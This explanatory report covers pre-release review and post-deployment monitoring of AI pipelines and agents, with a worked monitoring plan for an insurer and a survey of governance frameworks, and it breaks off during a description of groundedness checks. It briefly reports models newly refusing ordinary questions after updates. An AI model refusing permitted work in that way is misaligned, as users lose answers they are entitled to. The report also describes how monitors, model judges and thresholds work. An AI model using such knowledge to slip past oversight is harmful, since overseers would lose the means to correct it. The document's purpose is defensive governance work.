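# Governing AI Systems Before Release and Monitoring Them Afterwards: What Can Be Checked in Bounded Pipelines and in Agents

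## What the two-part approach is, and how a pipeline differs from an agent

Many organisations govern an AI system in two parts. The first is pre-release review, which is the assessment, testing and approval the system must pass before anyone uses it. The second is post-deployment monitoring, which covers any repeated measurement of the system and its immediate components once it is in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards institute NIST, uses the same scope for monitoring. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the EU AI Act makes monitoring a condition of compliance for high-risk systems.

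The review produces a baseline, the measured behaviour of the system at approval, and monitoring compares later behaviour with it. An alarm threshold is the value of a measurement at which someone must act. The provider that supplies the AI system and the deployer that uses it in its own work are often separate organisations that share these tasks. The deployer may know very little about what the provider changes.

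### Why neither part is enough alone

In a test before release, the tester controls the conditions by picking the cases, wording the requests and keeping the surrounding databases unchanged. Real customers phrase requests their own way, and a system that handles "cancel my subscription" may fail on "end my plan". In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the same tasks in five paraphrases each and found that some models handled the rewording much better than others.

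Even an identical request can produce different answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes a test in which researchers sent an open model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. They set the temperature to zero, so that the model always took the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), but still got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

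The cause was traffic on the server. The server handles requests in batches whose size varies with traffic, and batch size changes the order in which the chip adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounding. When the researchers rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers matched. In a separate speed test, the best version of this fix took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the ordinary software. A deployer that rents a hosted model usually cannot make this change itself, so a passed test has checked only one of a range of possible answers.

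The variation matters more when a system takes many steps. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and scored how consistently a model succeeded or failed:

$$C = \frac{(2p_1 - 1)^2 + (2p_2 - 1)^2 + \dots + (2p_T - 1)^2}{T}$$

Here *T* is the number of tasks, and $p_1$ to $p_T$ are the shares of successful runs on each task. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, since the score measures repeatability rather than quality. A task that succeeds in four runs out of five scores only 0.36. Consistency was low for every model, including releases from 2026, though the study covered just two benchmarks, one cut down to 26 tasks.

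A system can also change after approval. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes how providers update a hosted model's weights, safety policies and servers without changing its address. The deployer may then see lower accuracy, new refusals or broken output formats despite having changed nothing. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks on 189 such addresses from 10 providers over more than four months, and concludes that undisclosed changes are pervasive. The checks inferred these changes from shifts in the probabilities the models gave to single tokens, and flagged only large shifts, at least 12 standard deviations above an address's recent average.

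Pinning a model's version does not fully protect against changes in its behaviour. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares a pinned version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August on the same questions. At the low-effort setting, the model wrote out some reasoning in 59% of trials in June and in none in August. By August it had also begun to refuse two veterinary questions. But one measure of its yes-no bias was −0.273 both times, so anyone tracking only that measure would have missed these changes.

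Sometimes the model stays the same and the software around it changes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces a run of complaints about the company's coding tool to three separate product changes. Tests of the model alone would have missed all three. The software developer Willison (2026) highlighted an update that was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions left idle for over an hour. Instead, it cleared the reasoning at every later turn, which made the tool seem forgetful. Each of the three changes affected a different part of the traffic, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), so users described different symptoms.

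Monitoring alone has the opposite weakness, because it finds a fault only after the fault has affected someone. That is tolerable when the fault is a clumsy sentence, but much less so when it is a mistaken payment. Monitoring can also be slow. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* recounts that users began reporting worse answers in early August 2025, but that these reports were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. The company opened the investigation that found three infrastructure bugs only in late August, after the reports had become more frequent and persistent.

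Ground truth, the correct answer or real outcome against which an output can be scored, may come later still. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 teams, including one that helps clinicians obtain insurance approvals. That team gets its feedback through financial losses and delays in patients' approvals. A review before release can at least catch the errors that can be found without live patients, and it provides a baseline for comparison with later measurements.

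### From server logs to agents

Monitoring predates the AI systems it now has to cover. By 2008, software teams were adopting DevOps, which joins development to operations and builds automated checks into both. MLOps later applied the idea to machine learning, as Rao and colleagues recount.

Ordinary software monitoring tracks response times, availability and error rates, which is not enough for machine learning systems. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 sources, describes silent failures, in which a system stays online and returns technically valid responses while its predictions get worse. Teams therefore also began to check whether data fields were complete and whether the distribution of inputs or predictions had shifted. These checks suit a model that takes in a row of a table and returns a number. *Evaluating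 Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) points out that they assume this kind of structure, which agents lack because they write prose and make decisions in sequence.

With generative systems, the list grew to include correctness, relevance, toxicity and groundedness, which is the degree to which the source text supports an output. People can score these by reading the outputs, or they can use a model judge, a language model that scores another system's outputs or traces. Where a system retrieves documents before it writes, Naveed and colleagues want the retrieval and the writing scored separately, so that evaluators can tell whether a bad answer came from the wrong document or from a misreading of the right one. For agents, they also want the steps the agent takes scored, because it can reach a good final answer despite pointless loops or an unsafe action.

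### Who decides the next step

An insurer could use either kind of system. In a pipeline, every customer question about cover goes through the same steps. The system retrieves the relevant policy clauses, a language model drafts a reply, and a clerk approves or corrects the draft before it goes out. In an agent, the model handles the whole claim, requesting documents, editing records and making payments in whatever order it chooses.

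The insurer's first system is a bounded pipeline, which uses a generative model inside a fixed sequence of steps, with known inputs and a known kind of output. In an agent, the model itself chooses the next step and can act through tools. A run is everything an agent does on one task, from the instruction to the final state. A trace is the stored step-by-step record of a run or of one pass through a pipeline.

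The distinction goes back to Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, December 2024), which separates workflows, in which models and tools run "through predefined code paths", from agents, in which the model directs its own process and tool use. The glossary in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) bases the distinction on a loop in which an agent gathers context, acts, observes the outcome and repeats.

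Schluntz and Zhang recommended workflows for well-defined tasks, where predictability matters, and agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict how many steps a solution will take. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026), on assigning customs codes to goods, also attributes lower variance and easier debugging to fixed stages. A freely prompted agent, by contrast, "may loop, skip a required step, or act before checking a precondition", according to *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026). At the insurer, for example, such an agent could pay a claim before checking whether the policy was in force.

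Schluntz and Zhang also warned of compounding errors. If each step were right 99% of the time and errors were independent, a 20-step run would be error-free about 82% of the time. Real runs can do better because an agent sees the result of each action and may correct a mistake, but they can do worse if every later step relies on one wrong record.

### What bounds a system

"Bounded" is a matter of degree, and more than the order of steps goes into it.

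| What bounds a system | What it lets a checker do | The insurer's pipeline | The insurer's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed steps | Compare the same step across cases | Retrieve, draft, approve | The model picks the steps and their number |
| A limited set of actions | List the possible damage in advance | Writes a draft | Requests documents, edits records, pays |
| A checkable output | Score the output against a source | One reply, next to the clauses behind it | Changes spread over records and accounts |
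| No memory between cases | Treat each case as separate | Every question starts afresh | Notes from one claim can affect the next |

A system can lose one of these bounds and keep the others. Anthropic's list of workflows includes routing, where a model picks which of several fixed branches a case will follow, and a pattern in which a central model defines the subtasks and assigns them to other models. Although Anthropic calls the second pattern a workflow, it is like an agent in most of the ways that matter for monitoring.

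The set of actions available to a system can change without affecting how freely the model plans. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) distinguishes tools, which define what an agent can do, from configuration, which determines how far it proceeds without direction. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) contrasts a workflow that saves a drafted email with one that sends it. If the insurer removed its clerk, the retrieval and drafting would stay the same, but every wrong draft would reach a customer. The clerk catches these errors only if they read the drafts. Rabanser and colleagues similarly point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable working on its own.

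Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, also treat agency as a matter of degree, along four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (the power to affect the world), goal complexity and generality. They suggest that systems which only execute predefined workflows may need minimal oversight. That seems too lenient if it is based on autonomy alone, because a fixed sequence that automatically rejects claims has almost no autonomy but can do a great deal of harm. This is a reason to consider efficacy as well.

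In practice, many systems sold as agents are fairly bounded. Of the 20 cases Pan and colleagues studied, 16 used structured workflows, and 68% of the deployed systems in their wider survey ran at most 10 steps before a person stepped in. The insurance-approval system always goes through coverage lookup, a review of medical necessity and risk identification, but the model works freely within each stage. Other teams limited their systems to read-only access, or tested changes in an isolated environment before allowing them. The data end in November 2025 and draw disproportionately on the researchers' own networks, so they are better evidence of how teams bound their systems than of how many do so today.

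### Drift in inputs, in behaviour and in results

Drift is a change over time in inputs, behaviour or results that moves a system away from its baseline or its assigned goal. The insurer's pipeline can drift in each of these ways.

- **Inputs:** the cases coming in are different. After a storm, questions about flood damage, once rare, make up a third of the post.
- **Behaviour:** the system treats the same case differently. After a model update it declines to draft replies to questions it used to answer.
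- **Results:** the outcomes get worse, even if the questions and the drafting look the same. The insurer has changed its terms, the system still retrieves last year's clauses, and more customers receive wrong information.

For behaviour, *RADE* (2026) proposes a very plain measure, the probability *D* that two successive versions choose a different outcome for the same request. In practice a deployer estimates it on a stored set of test requests:

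$$D \approx \frac{\text{stored requests whose outcome changed}}{\text{all stored requests}}$$

An outcome here is a type of response, such as answering, abstaining or passing the case to a person. If the insurer keeps 500 old questions and 15 of them switch from a draft to a refusal after an update, *D* is 3%.

Whether 3% is a large difference depends on how often one version disagrees with itself when run twice. Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023, found self-disagreement rates of 2.8% and 7.0%, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). The insurer should therefore run the old version twice before attributing the difference to the new one. It should read the 15 switched questions in any case, since some of the refusals may be improvements. When the system still replies, *D* also misses any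 change in what the reply says, such as a draft that now cites the wrong clause.

Drift in the insurer's agent can also build up through delayed effects of tools, corrupted memory and shifting workloads, as *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) describes. Two versions of the agent may handle the file quite differently but both end in "claim paid", and *D* would then be zero.

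## Before release: writing the monitoring plan from a governance framework

A monitoring plan sets out what an organisation will measure once a system is in use, which results count as an alarm, and who must act on one. The organisation should write it during the pre-release review, because the review supplies most of the contents. Ranking the possible harms shows what to measure, and the tests provide the baseline. If the organisation waited until after launch, it would have to take its baseline from a system that might already be going wrong.

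Several governance frameworks call for a plan of this kind, but they leave the organisation to fill it in.

### The work in order

The plan starts with what the system is for and where its job ends. A good checklist for this comes from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks and issued a framework for its examiners on 4 November 2026. The title of the notice, *Super Intelligence* (2026), is the agency's new term for AI in general. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may write down what a system should and should not do, who can start it, which data it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it.

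The insurer's pipeline deals only with home insurance, and it does not decide claims, quote premiums or send anything. Monitors can later check the pipeline against these limits. For example, a draft that promises a payout breaks the limits, even if the customer turns out to be owed the money.

The next step is to rank the harms. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates the severity of a failure from its likelihood. A failure is worse if the system can change records as well as read them, or if nobody can undo the action. It is more likely if the system has a lot of autonomy, a complex task, contact with untrusted data, or an outside vendor who reveals little about how the system works.

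The insurer's worst error is probably telling customers that they aren't covered when they are. A customer who is wrongly told that the policy excludes flood damage may never claim or complain, so nobody corrects the mistake. Wrongly telling customers that they are covered is costly too, but that mistake comes to light when they claim.

Ranking systems by consequence can put a simple one above a sophisticated one. For example, a rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting (OCC, 2026).

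A company can also use the ranking to decide how closely people supervise the system. Dayos, an automation company in one of IMDA's case studies, replaced its IT ticketing system with an agent. Dayos first scored every type of ticket on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of tickets alone, including password resets and similar requests, and a reviewer audits a sample of them every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The case study reports cost savings but no error rates, so it shows little more than that a company can sort its work this way.

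For the tests, IMDA recommends running the whole workflow repeatedly under realistic conditions. In another of its case studies, the consultancy Knovel checked whether an internal assistant at City Developments, a property company, let users see data from other parts of the business. Knovel logged in through accounts with restricted access, gradually steered each conversation towards forbidden topics, and compared the answers with those an authorised account received. The insurer could copy this method by opening a session for one customer and gradually steering the conversation towards another customer's policy.

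In a trial by Google and Singaporean government agencies, an agent that helped people apply for social assistance often included personal details the application did not need, sometimes because it treated all the information it had as required. The pipeline might make the same mistake and repeat a remark about the customer's health in a drafted reply about storm damage.

Test results are useful as a baseline only if the insurer also records the model version, prompt, settings and set of policy clauses it tested. Otherwise nobody can tell later which of them changed. Some figures, such as how often clerks correct a draft, need a pilot with real customers. IMDA recommends a gradual rollout anyway. GovTech, which builds digital services for Singapore's government, gave coding assistants to its own staff for use on lower-risk systems before starting to extend them to other agencies. If the pilot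 uses experienced clerks, they will probably correct more mistakes than newer colleagues will, so the correction rate could fall after launch even if the drafts are no better.

Each measurement should relate to a harm on the list. Participants in workshops that Rao and colleagues held for NIST warned of the streetlight effect, the habit of searching wherever data are plentiful. The insurer can easily time its replies, but to find a wrong "no" it needs a second clerk to re-read letters. The participants also mentioned Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being informative once people are under pressure to improve it. If clerks know that management wants few corrections, they may correct fewer errors.

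Every measurement then needs an alarm threshold and a planned response. IMDA suggests that low-priority alerts can wait for a scheduled review, while serious ones may require halting the system until a person has reviewed the problem. The threshold must also allow for chance, since results from a small weekly sample will vary by a few points even if the system hasn't changed.

Someone must be responsible for the monitoring and able to stop the system. One NIST workshop participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" For a report-drafting tool at PwC Singapore, the business owner answers for its use, a risk team advises on controls, the developers watch for model changes, and the users check the drafts. This division is sensible, but the people who notice a change are not the person who answers for the tool, so a plan that divides the work this way must also name who can switch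 the tool off. Stopping a system is realistic only while clerks can still write replies unaided, and IMDA warns that staff may lose such skills as agents take over the work.

Finally, the plan lists the events that require a new review. IMDA groups them as technical (a model update), environmental (a change in the business), performance-related (odd or worse behaviour) and regulatory. It suggests a lighter review for minor changes such as prompt refinements, and a full one for a new model or more autonomy. A lighter review may not be enough for prompt changes, because one edited sentence can affect every reply. The team can rerun the stored test questions after each edit with little effort, and use the results to decide how thorough the review should be.

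### A plan for the insurer's pipeline

The figures in both tables are invented, but the entries are about as specific as a real plan should be.

| Part of the plan | The insurer's entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Drafts replies to questions about home-insurance cover; a clerk approves, corrects or discards each one |
| Limits | No claim decisions, no premiums, no sending; reads only the policy clauses and the customer's own policy |
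| Harms, worst first | Customer wrongly told a loss is not covered; another customer's details revealed; customer wrongly told a loss is covered; unclear reply |
| Tests | 500 past questions with answers that two senior clerks agreed, each run twice; 100 reworded questions; attempts to extract another customer's data; letters with hidden instructions to the model |
| Baseline | Results for the approved version, plus a four-week pilot with ten clerks; model version, prompt, settings and clause set on file |
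| Owner | Head of customer correspondence, who can stop the pipeline without asking IT or the vendor; a named deputy |
| Fallback | Clerks write the replies themselves |
| Events that force a new review | New model or vendor; new policy terms; a new type of customer or insurance; a change in the law; any alarm without an explanation after five working days; any proposal to send replies without a clerk |

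The second table covers what the insurer measures each week.

| Measurement | Baseline | Alarm threshold | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right clause retrieved | 97% | Below 93% | Check the clause set the same day |
| Draft fully supported by the clauses | 96% | Below 92% | A second clerk checks every draft before it goes out |
| Draft declines to answer | 2% | Above 5% | Rerun the 500 questions |
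| Clerk changes the substance of a draft | 12% | Above 18% or below 6% | A second clerk re-reads a sample |
| "Not covered" reply that a second clerk finds wrong | 0.5% | Above 2% | Stop "not covered" drafts and correct the letters |
| Another customer's details in a draft | None | One case | Stop the pipeline |

The plan sets an upper and a lower threshold for the clerks' corrections, because a rise suggests that the drafts have got worse, while a fall could mean either that they have improved or that the clerks have stopped reading them. IMDA recommends tracking how often people override a system and how quickly they respond, since few overrides and fast approvals can both be signs of rubber-stamping.

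### Checking the plan for gaps

Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories, which are useful for checking a finished draft. The insurer's plan is strongest on functionality, which is whether the system still works as intended. It covers human factors, the way people and the system interact, for the clerks but not for the customers. A customer might misunderstand an accurate letter, so the insurer should also measure complaints and repeat questions.

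The plan has no entry for operational monitoring, which covers the infrastructure. If the retrieval service fails and the model drafts from general knowledge, the weekly sample may take days to reveal it, whereas a count of drafts with no clause attached would show it within the hour. The plan also tests security before release but doesn't monitor it afterwards. The insurer could repeat its test attacks every quarter and log letters that seem to contain instructions to the model.

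For compliance, the plan should name who checks the vendor's terms of use and the rules on keeping records. The sixth category, large-scale impacts, is the hardest to fill. For example, the insurer might ask whether customers who write in a second language receive more wrong refusals. It would have to compare groups of customers to find out, but it may hold no data on language or have no good legal reason to collect any.

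The categories came from a literature review and three virtual workshops in April and May 2025. The review began with 23 papers and grew to 87. One workshop had 33 federal staff, another had 26 outside experts, and the third had 157 members of a NIST consortium. The document gives a total of over 250 participants, but these figures add up to 216. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements into categories, and the team did the same with excerpts from the papers.

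Its main finding is that people agree on the need for monitoring but lack trusted methods for it. Difficulties common to all categories include poor visibility into models, rapid change, weak incentives, and the cost of computing and qualified staff. People mostly asked how to measure functionality, but for compliance they asked what to measure. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature, which may mean that researchers have neglected them. Participants also reported gaps in the entries a plan needs most, such as performance baselines, the thresholds that should trigger a correction, and what to do about an anomaly.

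This evidence reflects what informed people found difficult by mid-2025. The organisers invited the participants to the smaller workshops, and more than half of the participants at the largest workshop described themselves as academic researchers. The evidence therefore cannot show how many organisations monitor their systems or whether any method reduces harm.

### What each framework adds

The insurer could build this plan on any of five frameworks. The broadest is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary document from 2023. Its item Manage 4.1 calls for a post-deployment monitoring plan with ways to gather input from users, appeal or override a result, respond to and recover from incidents, manage changes, and retire the system. This list is useful for finding gaps in the insurer's draft, which has no way for a customer to contest a reply and no plan for retiring the pipeline.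 Manage 4.1 doesn't specify measurements, thresholds or a schedule.

ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is a standard for managing AI across an organisation, and outside auditors can certify compliance with it. The organisation must decide what to monitor, how and when, and must carry out internal audits and management reviews. Somebody is therefore likely to look at the insurer's weekly figures. But a certificate covers the management system, so a company could hold one and still run a pipeline whose recorded error rate is poor.

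Article 72 of the EU AI Act legally binds only providers of high-risk systems. They must actively collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's lifetime, following a plan that forms part of the technical documentation. Under the original Act, a binding template for the plan was due by 2 February 2026. The amended text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, instead requires the Commission to adopt guidance with a template by 2 September 2027.

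The start date for the high-risk duties has also been shifting. The Act first set 2 August 2026 for the uses on its own list. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying this to 2 December 2027 at the latest, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The binding dates are in Article 113 of the amended Act. Under the proposed timetable, a provider could have the template only three months before its plan is due, which is a good reason to start without the template. The Act's list includes systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. A tool that drafts letters about home insurance is probably outside it.

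In April 2026, three US federal agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, which covers how banks validate and monitor quantitative models. The new guidance, issued as the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) (Bulletin 2026-13) and the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2, excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The exclusion depends on the type of model, so it applies even to a tightly bounded pipeline that uses generative AI. The guidance also sets no enforceable standards for the models it does cover.

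Banks still have to control the tools they use that fall outside the guidance. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, a vendor's blog post, quotes a footnote under which a bank's own risk management should guide those controls. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers must sort out their concerns about agents for themselves. The agencies said they would soon issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, but there was no clear public sign of it by early December 2026.

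Other documents have partly filled the gap. In September 2026, the umbrella group for the state agencies that supervise about 79% of US banks published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examining AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). The OCC followed in November with a framework that it describes as more applicable to generative and agentic AI. One of the framework's sixteen components is performance monitoring. Morrison Foerster's summary adds that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, which supports the insurer's threshold of a single case for leaked details. The framework sets no requirements for banks, and much of it describes things a bank "may" or "could" do.

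Singapore's framework (version 1.5, May 2026) gives the most practical help with writing the plan. It covers what to log, which kinds of alert to set, how to respond and when to review a change. The framework is voluntary and gives no numbers for the thresholds. IMDA wrote it for agents, so the insurer can skip much of it for a pipeline, such as the advice on giving each agent its own identity. IMDA drew on feedback from more than 60 companies for this version. The case studies mostly describe what companies set up, with little on how often the controls caught anything.

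### What the provider and the deployer each know

The insurer rents its model from a provider and may not hear of changes to it. The provider does not see the customers' letters, the clerks' corrections or the eventual claims. According to research cited by Rao and colleagues, a developer does not know how customers use its model unless a deployer monitors that use and shares what it finds.

Article 72 makes the provider responsible for monitoring, but much of the data has to come from deployers. Article 26 therefore requires deployers of high-risk systems to monitor them against the provider's instructions and report risks back. A company can be both provider and deployer. If the insurer built a high-risk system on a rented model and put it into service under its own name, the insurer would be the system's provider and responsible for the monitoring plan, while the model's developer would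 be a supplier.

The contract then largely determines what the supplier has to reveal. IMDA advises deployers to use it to settle security, performance guarantees and data protection, and to ask for disclosure of what the product can do and how it handles data. The insurer should also ask for advance notice of model changes, a fixed version for as long as possible, and a contact who will answer questions about an alarm. A small deployer may get none of this, in which case IMDA advises finding an alternative or narrowing the use, for example by keeping sensitive data out of it. The drug company MSD similarly restricted the agents built into its vendors' software, which by default may act only inside that vendor's own product.

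Rao and colleagues also warn that a deployer's staff may have an approved tool and still put some questions to a chatbot through a personal account. The pipeline's logs would not record a clerk doing this, so the insurer's figures would cover only part of the AI its staff use to answer customers.

In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) spread responsibility for agents even more widely, across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects. They conclude that none of these can make an agent reliable and secure alone. This is true, but it could become an excuse for avoiding responsibility. The insurer's customers deal only with the insurer, and IMDA holds that the organisation deploying a system remains accountable for what the system does.

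### What the insurer may log

The fullest log would keep every letter, retrieved clause, draft and correction, but it would also be a large new store of personal data. People who write about a burst pipe may also mention an illness, a divorce or the weeks when their house will be empty.

Removing names is not enough to protect users' privacy. Rao and colleagues cite work on agents which found that timestamps and activity details, of the kind an incident report might contain, could help an outsider identify the user. They also cite a trade-off between privacy and granularity. A weekly count of refusals does not identify any user, but it cannot show why the model refused. Sharing data is harder still, because the law may forbid passing on personal data in logs without consent, and a provider's promises to business customers may also rule it out.

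Some monitoring advice can conflict with privacy law. IMDA recommends preventing anyone from deleting problematic runs from logs, so that investigators can rely on the logs. Under EU data protection law, organisations may keep personal data only as long as they need it for the purpose they are using it for, and people can often have their data erased. The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

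One reasonable approach is to keep two records. The long-term record would hold a case number, the time, the versions of the model and prompt, the clauses retrieved, the scores and the clerk's decision. The text of letters and drafts would go into a second record that few people can read, and would be deleted on a fixed date unless it is needed for an open investigation. Because the case number still links to a customer, the long-term record also needs protection and its own time limit.

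Once the insurer deletes the letters, it cannot score them again with a better method or check whether a fault discovered in June already existed in January. The 500 test questions have to last for years, so staff should rewrite them with invented names and circumstances before storing them, but keep the spelling mistakes and muddled phrasing, which are part of what makes real letters difficult.

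### Whether to reuse an existing framework

Most sizeable companies already have risk committees, internal auditors and rules for buying software. Adding AI to these arrangements avoids the need to invent new ones and puts the pipeline's owner in a hierarchy that people already understand. Harker (2026) similarly argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners have some of the tools they need. The OCC tells its examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. Article 72 lets certain financial institutions build AI monitoring into the governance arrangements that financial services law already requires, provided the protection is equivalent.

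One participant in the NIST workshops complained that an organisation can take months to approve even a field study that is exempt from the usual rules on human subjects. If a second AI committee duplicates existing reviews and adds a similar delay, teams will be tempted to describe their projects as something other than AI.

The objection is that older frameworks assume a stable system with a known task. For example, a bank validates a credit model, uses it for a year and then validates it again. IMDA notes that agents' autonomy complicates responsibilities that organisations have tied to static workflows. The federal agencies said they left generative AI out of the April guidance because it was changing quickly. In late September, Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that federal banking agencies had spent the year putting agents outside their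 guidance, while state attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite.

The objection has limited force for the insurer's pipeline, because the existing roles, audits and approval stages will mostly fit a system this bounded. The annual validation schedule does not fit, because the vendor can change the model on any day. Weekly measurements, and reviews that start when something changes, should therefore replace it. The OCC's framework allows the scope and frequency of checks to vary with how quickly a system changes and how much it relies on models that a third party keeps updating.

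The monitoring plan is harder to write for the insurer's agent. The company can name an owner, list the agent's tools and forbid certain payments. But it cannot write down every sequence of steps the agent might take on a claim, so the entries for tests and baseline would cover only a sample of what the agent could do. Bengio and colleagues describe governance for agents as only beginning to emerge, and find that practice is least settled for systems of several agents and for their supply chains. The insurer can use an existing framework to decide who should be accountable for the agent, but will find much less help there in deciding what that person should measure.

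## What can be checked in a bounded pipeline

The insurer's pipeline always retrieves clauses, drafts a reply and waits for a clerk, so the team knows what should enter and leave each stage and can store the inputs and outputs. The same task recurs thousands of times, so the team also has enough cases to compare figures from month to month. When a reply is wrong, someone can search the trace for the stage where the mistake first appears.

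Naveed and colleagues divide a production system into five layers. Preprocessing covers loading and cleaning data before the model receives it, such as a nightly import of policy terms. Inference covers the path from a prepared input to the model's output, including retrieval. The agentic layer, which only agents have, covers planning, memory and tool use. The serving infrastructure is the computers and networks that run the system. The application and business layer is where clerks and customers use the replies.

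A fault can start in one layer and become visible in another. If the nightly import fails, the servers and the model may still appear to work normally, and the first sign may be that clerks are correcting more drafts. None of the 94 sources in the review covers all five layers, and only eight cover four. Most focus on inference, so a team buying a monitoring tool should ask which layers it leaves out.

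### One letter through the pipeline

Suppose a customer writes that rainwater ran in under the cellar door during Tuesday's storm, and asks whether the policy covers the damage and how much of it they must pay themselves.

Before the pipeline processes the letter, software can look up the policy number, confirm that the policy is for a home, and check that the letter is in a language the team has tested. Letters that fail go straight to a clerk.

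Checking the mix of letters requires a whole week's post. One simple measure is half the sum of the changes in each topic's share:

$$d = \frac{|p_1 - q_1| + |p_2 - q_2| + \dots + |p_k - q_k|}{2}$$

Here *k* is the number of topics, $p_1$ to $p_k$ are their shares at approval, and $q_1$ to $q_k$ are their shares this week. Suppose burst pipes made up 40% of letters at approval, theft 25%, storm damage 20%, floods 5% and everything else 10%. In the week after the storm, the shares are 25%, 15%, 20%, 33% and 7%, in the same order. The changes add up to 56 percentage points, so *d* is half of that, 0.28, meaning 28% of the letters have moved to a different topic.

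A change in the mix of topics can make an unchanged system look worse. If the clauses fully support 85% of drafts about floods and 98% of all other drafts, the change in mix lowers the overall figure from 97% to 94% that week. Reporting each topic separately avoids this confusion.

The next check is whether retrieval found the right clauses. Staff can mark the necessary clauses for the 500 test questions once, and software can then count how many of them retrieval returns. Nobody has marked the clauses for a live letter, so a person or a model judge has to assess a sample. Exact rules can still detect some retrieval faults on every letter, such as an empty result or a clause from terms the insurer has withdrawn.

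The draft needs checks for groundedness and for required and forbidden content. A reply about a flood must state the excess (the part of the loss that the customer pays) and the deadline for reporting damage. No reply may promise a payment. A phrase search finds "we will pay" but misses "the money should reach you soon", so a model judge should also check for promises.

Exact rules work well for checking format. *GANDR* (2026) describes a system for answering legal questions in which one rule confirms that the five labelled parts of an answer appear in order. Another rule requires at least one citation, and fails the answer if any citation refers to something outside the eight retrieved passages. These rules don't need a language model, so they take little enough compute to run on every answer. But a citation can refer to a retrieved passage that doesn't support the sentence, so the system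 also has a model label each claim as supported, partly supported, unsupported or miscited.

Software also records how long each reply took and how many tokens it used. These figures matter for the budget, and a sudden change in them can be a sign that the model is behaving differently.

At the last stage, the clerk approves, corrects or discards the draft. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lists the acceptance rate and the edit distance (how much of the text a user changed) as measures that need no extra labelling by experts. Edit distance is a poor measure of how serious an error was, because inserting the word "not" reverses the answer, and a clerk may rewrite half the letter just because they dislike the tone. The insurer could ask clerks to choose a reason for each correction, such as a wrong fact, a missing fact or style.

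All of these checks belong to one of four kinds.

| Kind of check | In the insurer's pipeline | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rule | Policy number, withdrawn clauses, format, forbidden phrases | A known fault, every time, on every letter | Faults that nobody wrote a rule for; the same meaning in other words |
| Statistical comparison | Topic mix, refusals, delay, cost, correction rate | Widespread or gradual change, even if the cause is unknown | A rare but serious error; whether a change does any harm |
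| Model judge | Groundedness, implied promises | Errors of meaning, in far more letters than staff could read | Subtle errors, and errors the judge would make itself |
| Human review | The clerk's decision; a second clerk on a sample | Errors that take knowledge of insurance or of the customer to notice | Errors in drafts that nobody reads properly |

Human review is the usual standard for the other three, but people also find this work difficult. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained 18 annotators to compare answers with source passages, sentence by sentence. Individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, rising to 89% when two of them agreed.

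### How a groundedness check works

The pipeline drafts this reply to the customer with the wet cellar: "Your policy covers rainwater that came in under the cellar door. You pay the first €250, and you have 14 days to report the damage. We will also pay for a hotel while the house dries out."

The clerk could not tell from a single score which part of the reply to correct, so many checkers split the reply into separate claims and test each one. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-step method.

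1. A language model splits each sentence into claims that make sense alone. It has to keep details such as "not", amounts and dates. It receives only the reply, so the policy text cannot influence how it words the claims.
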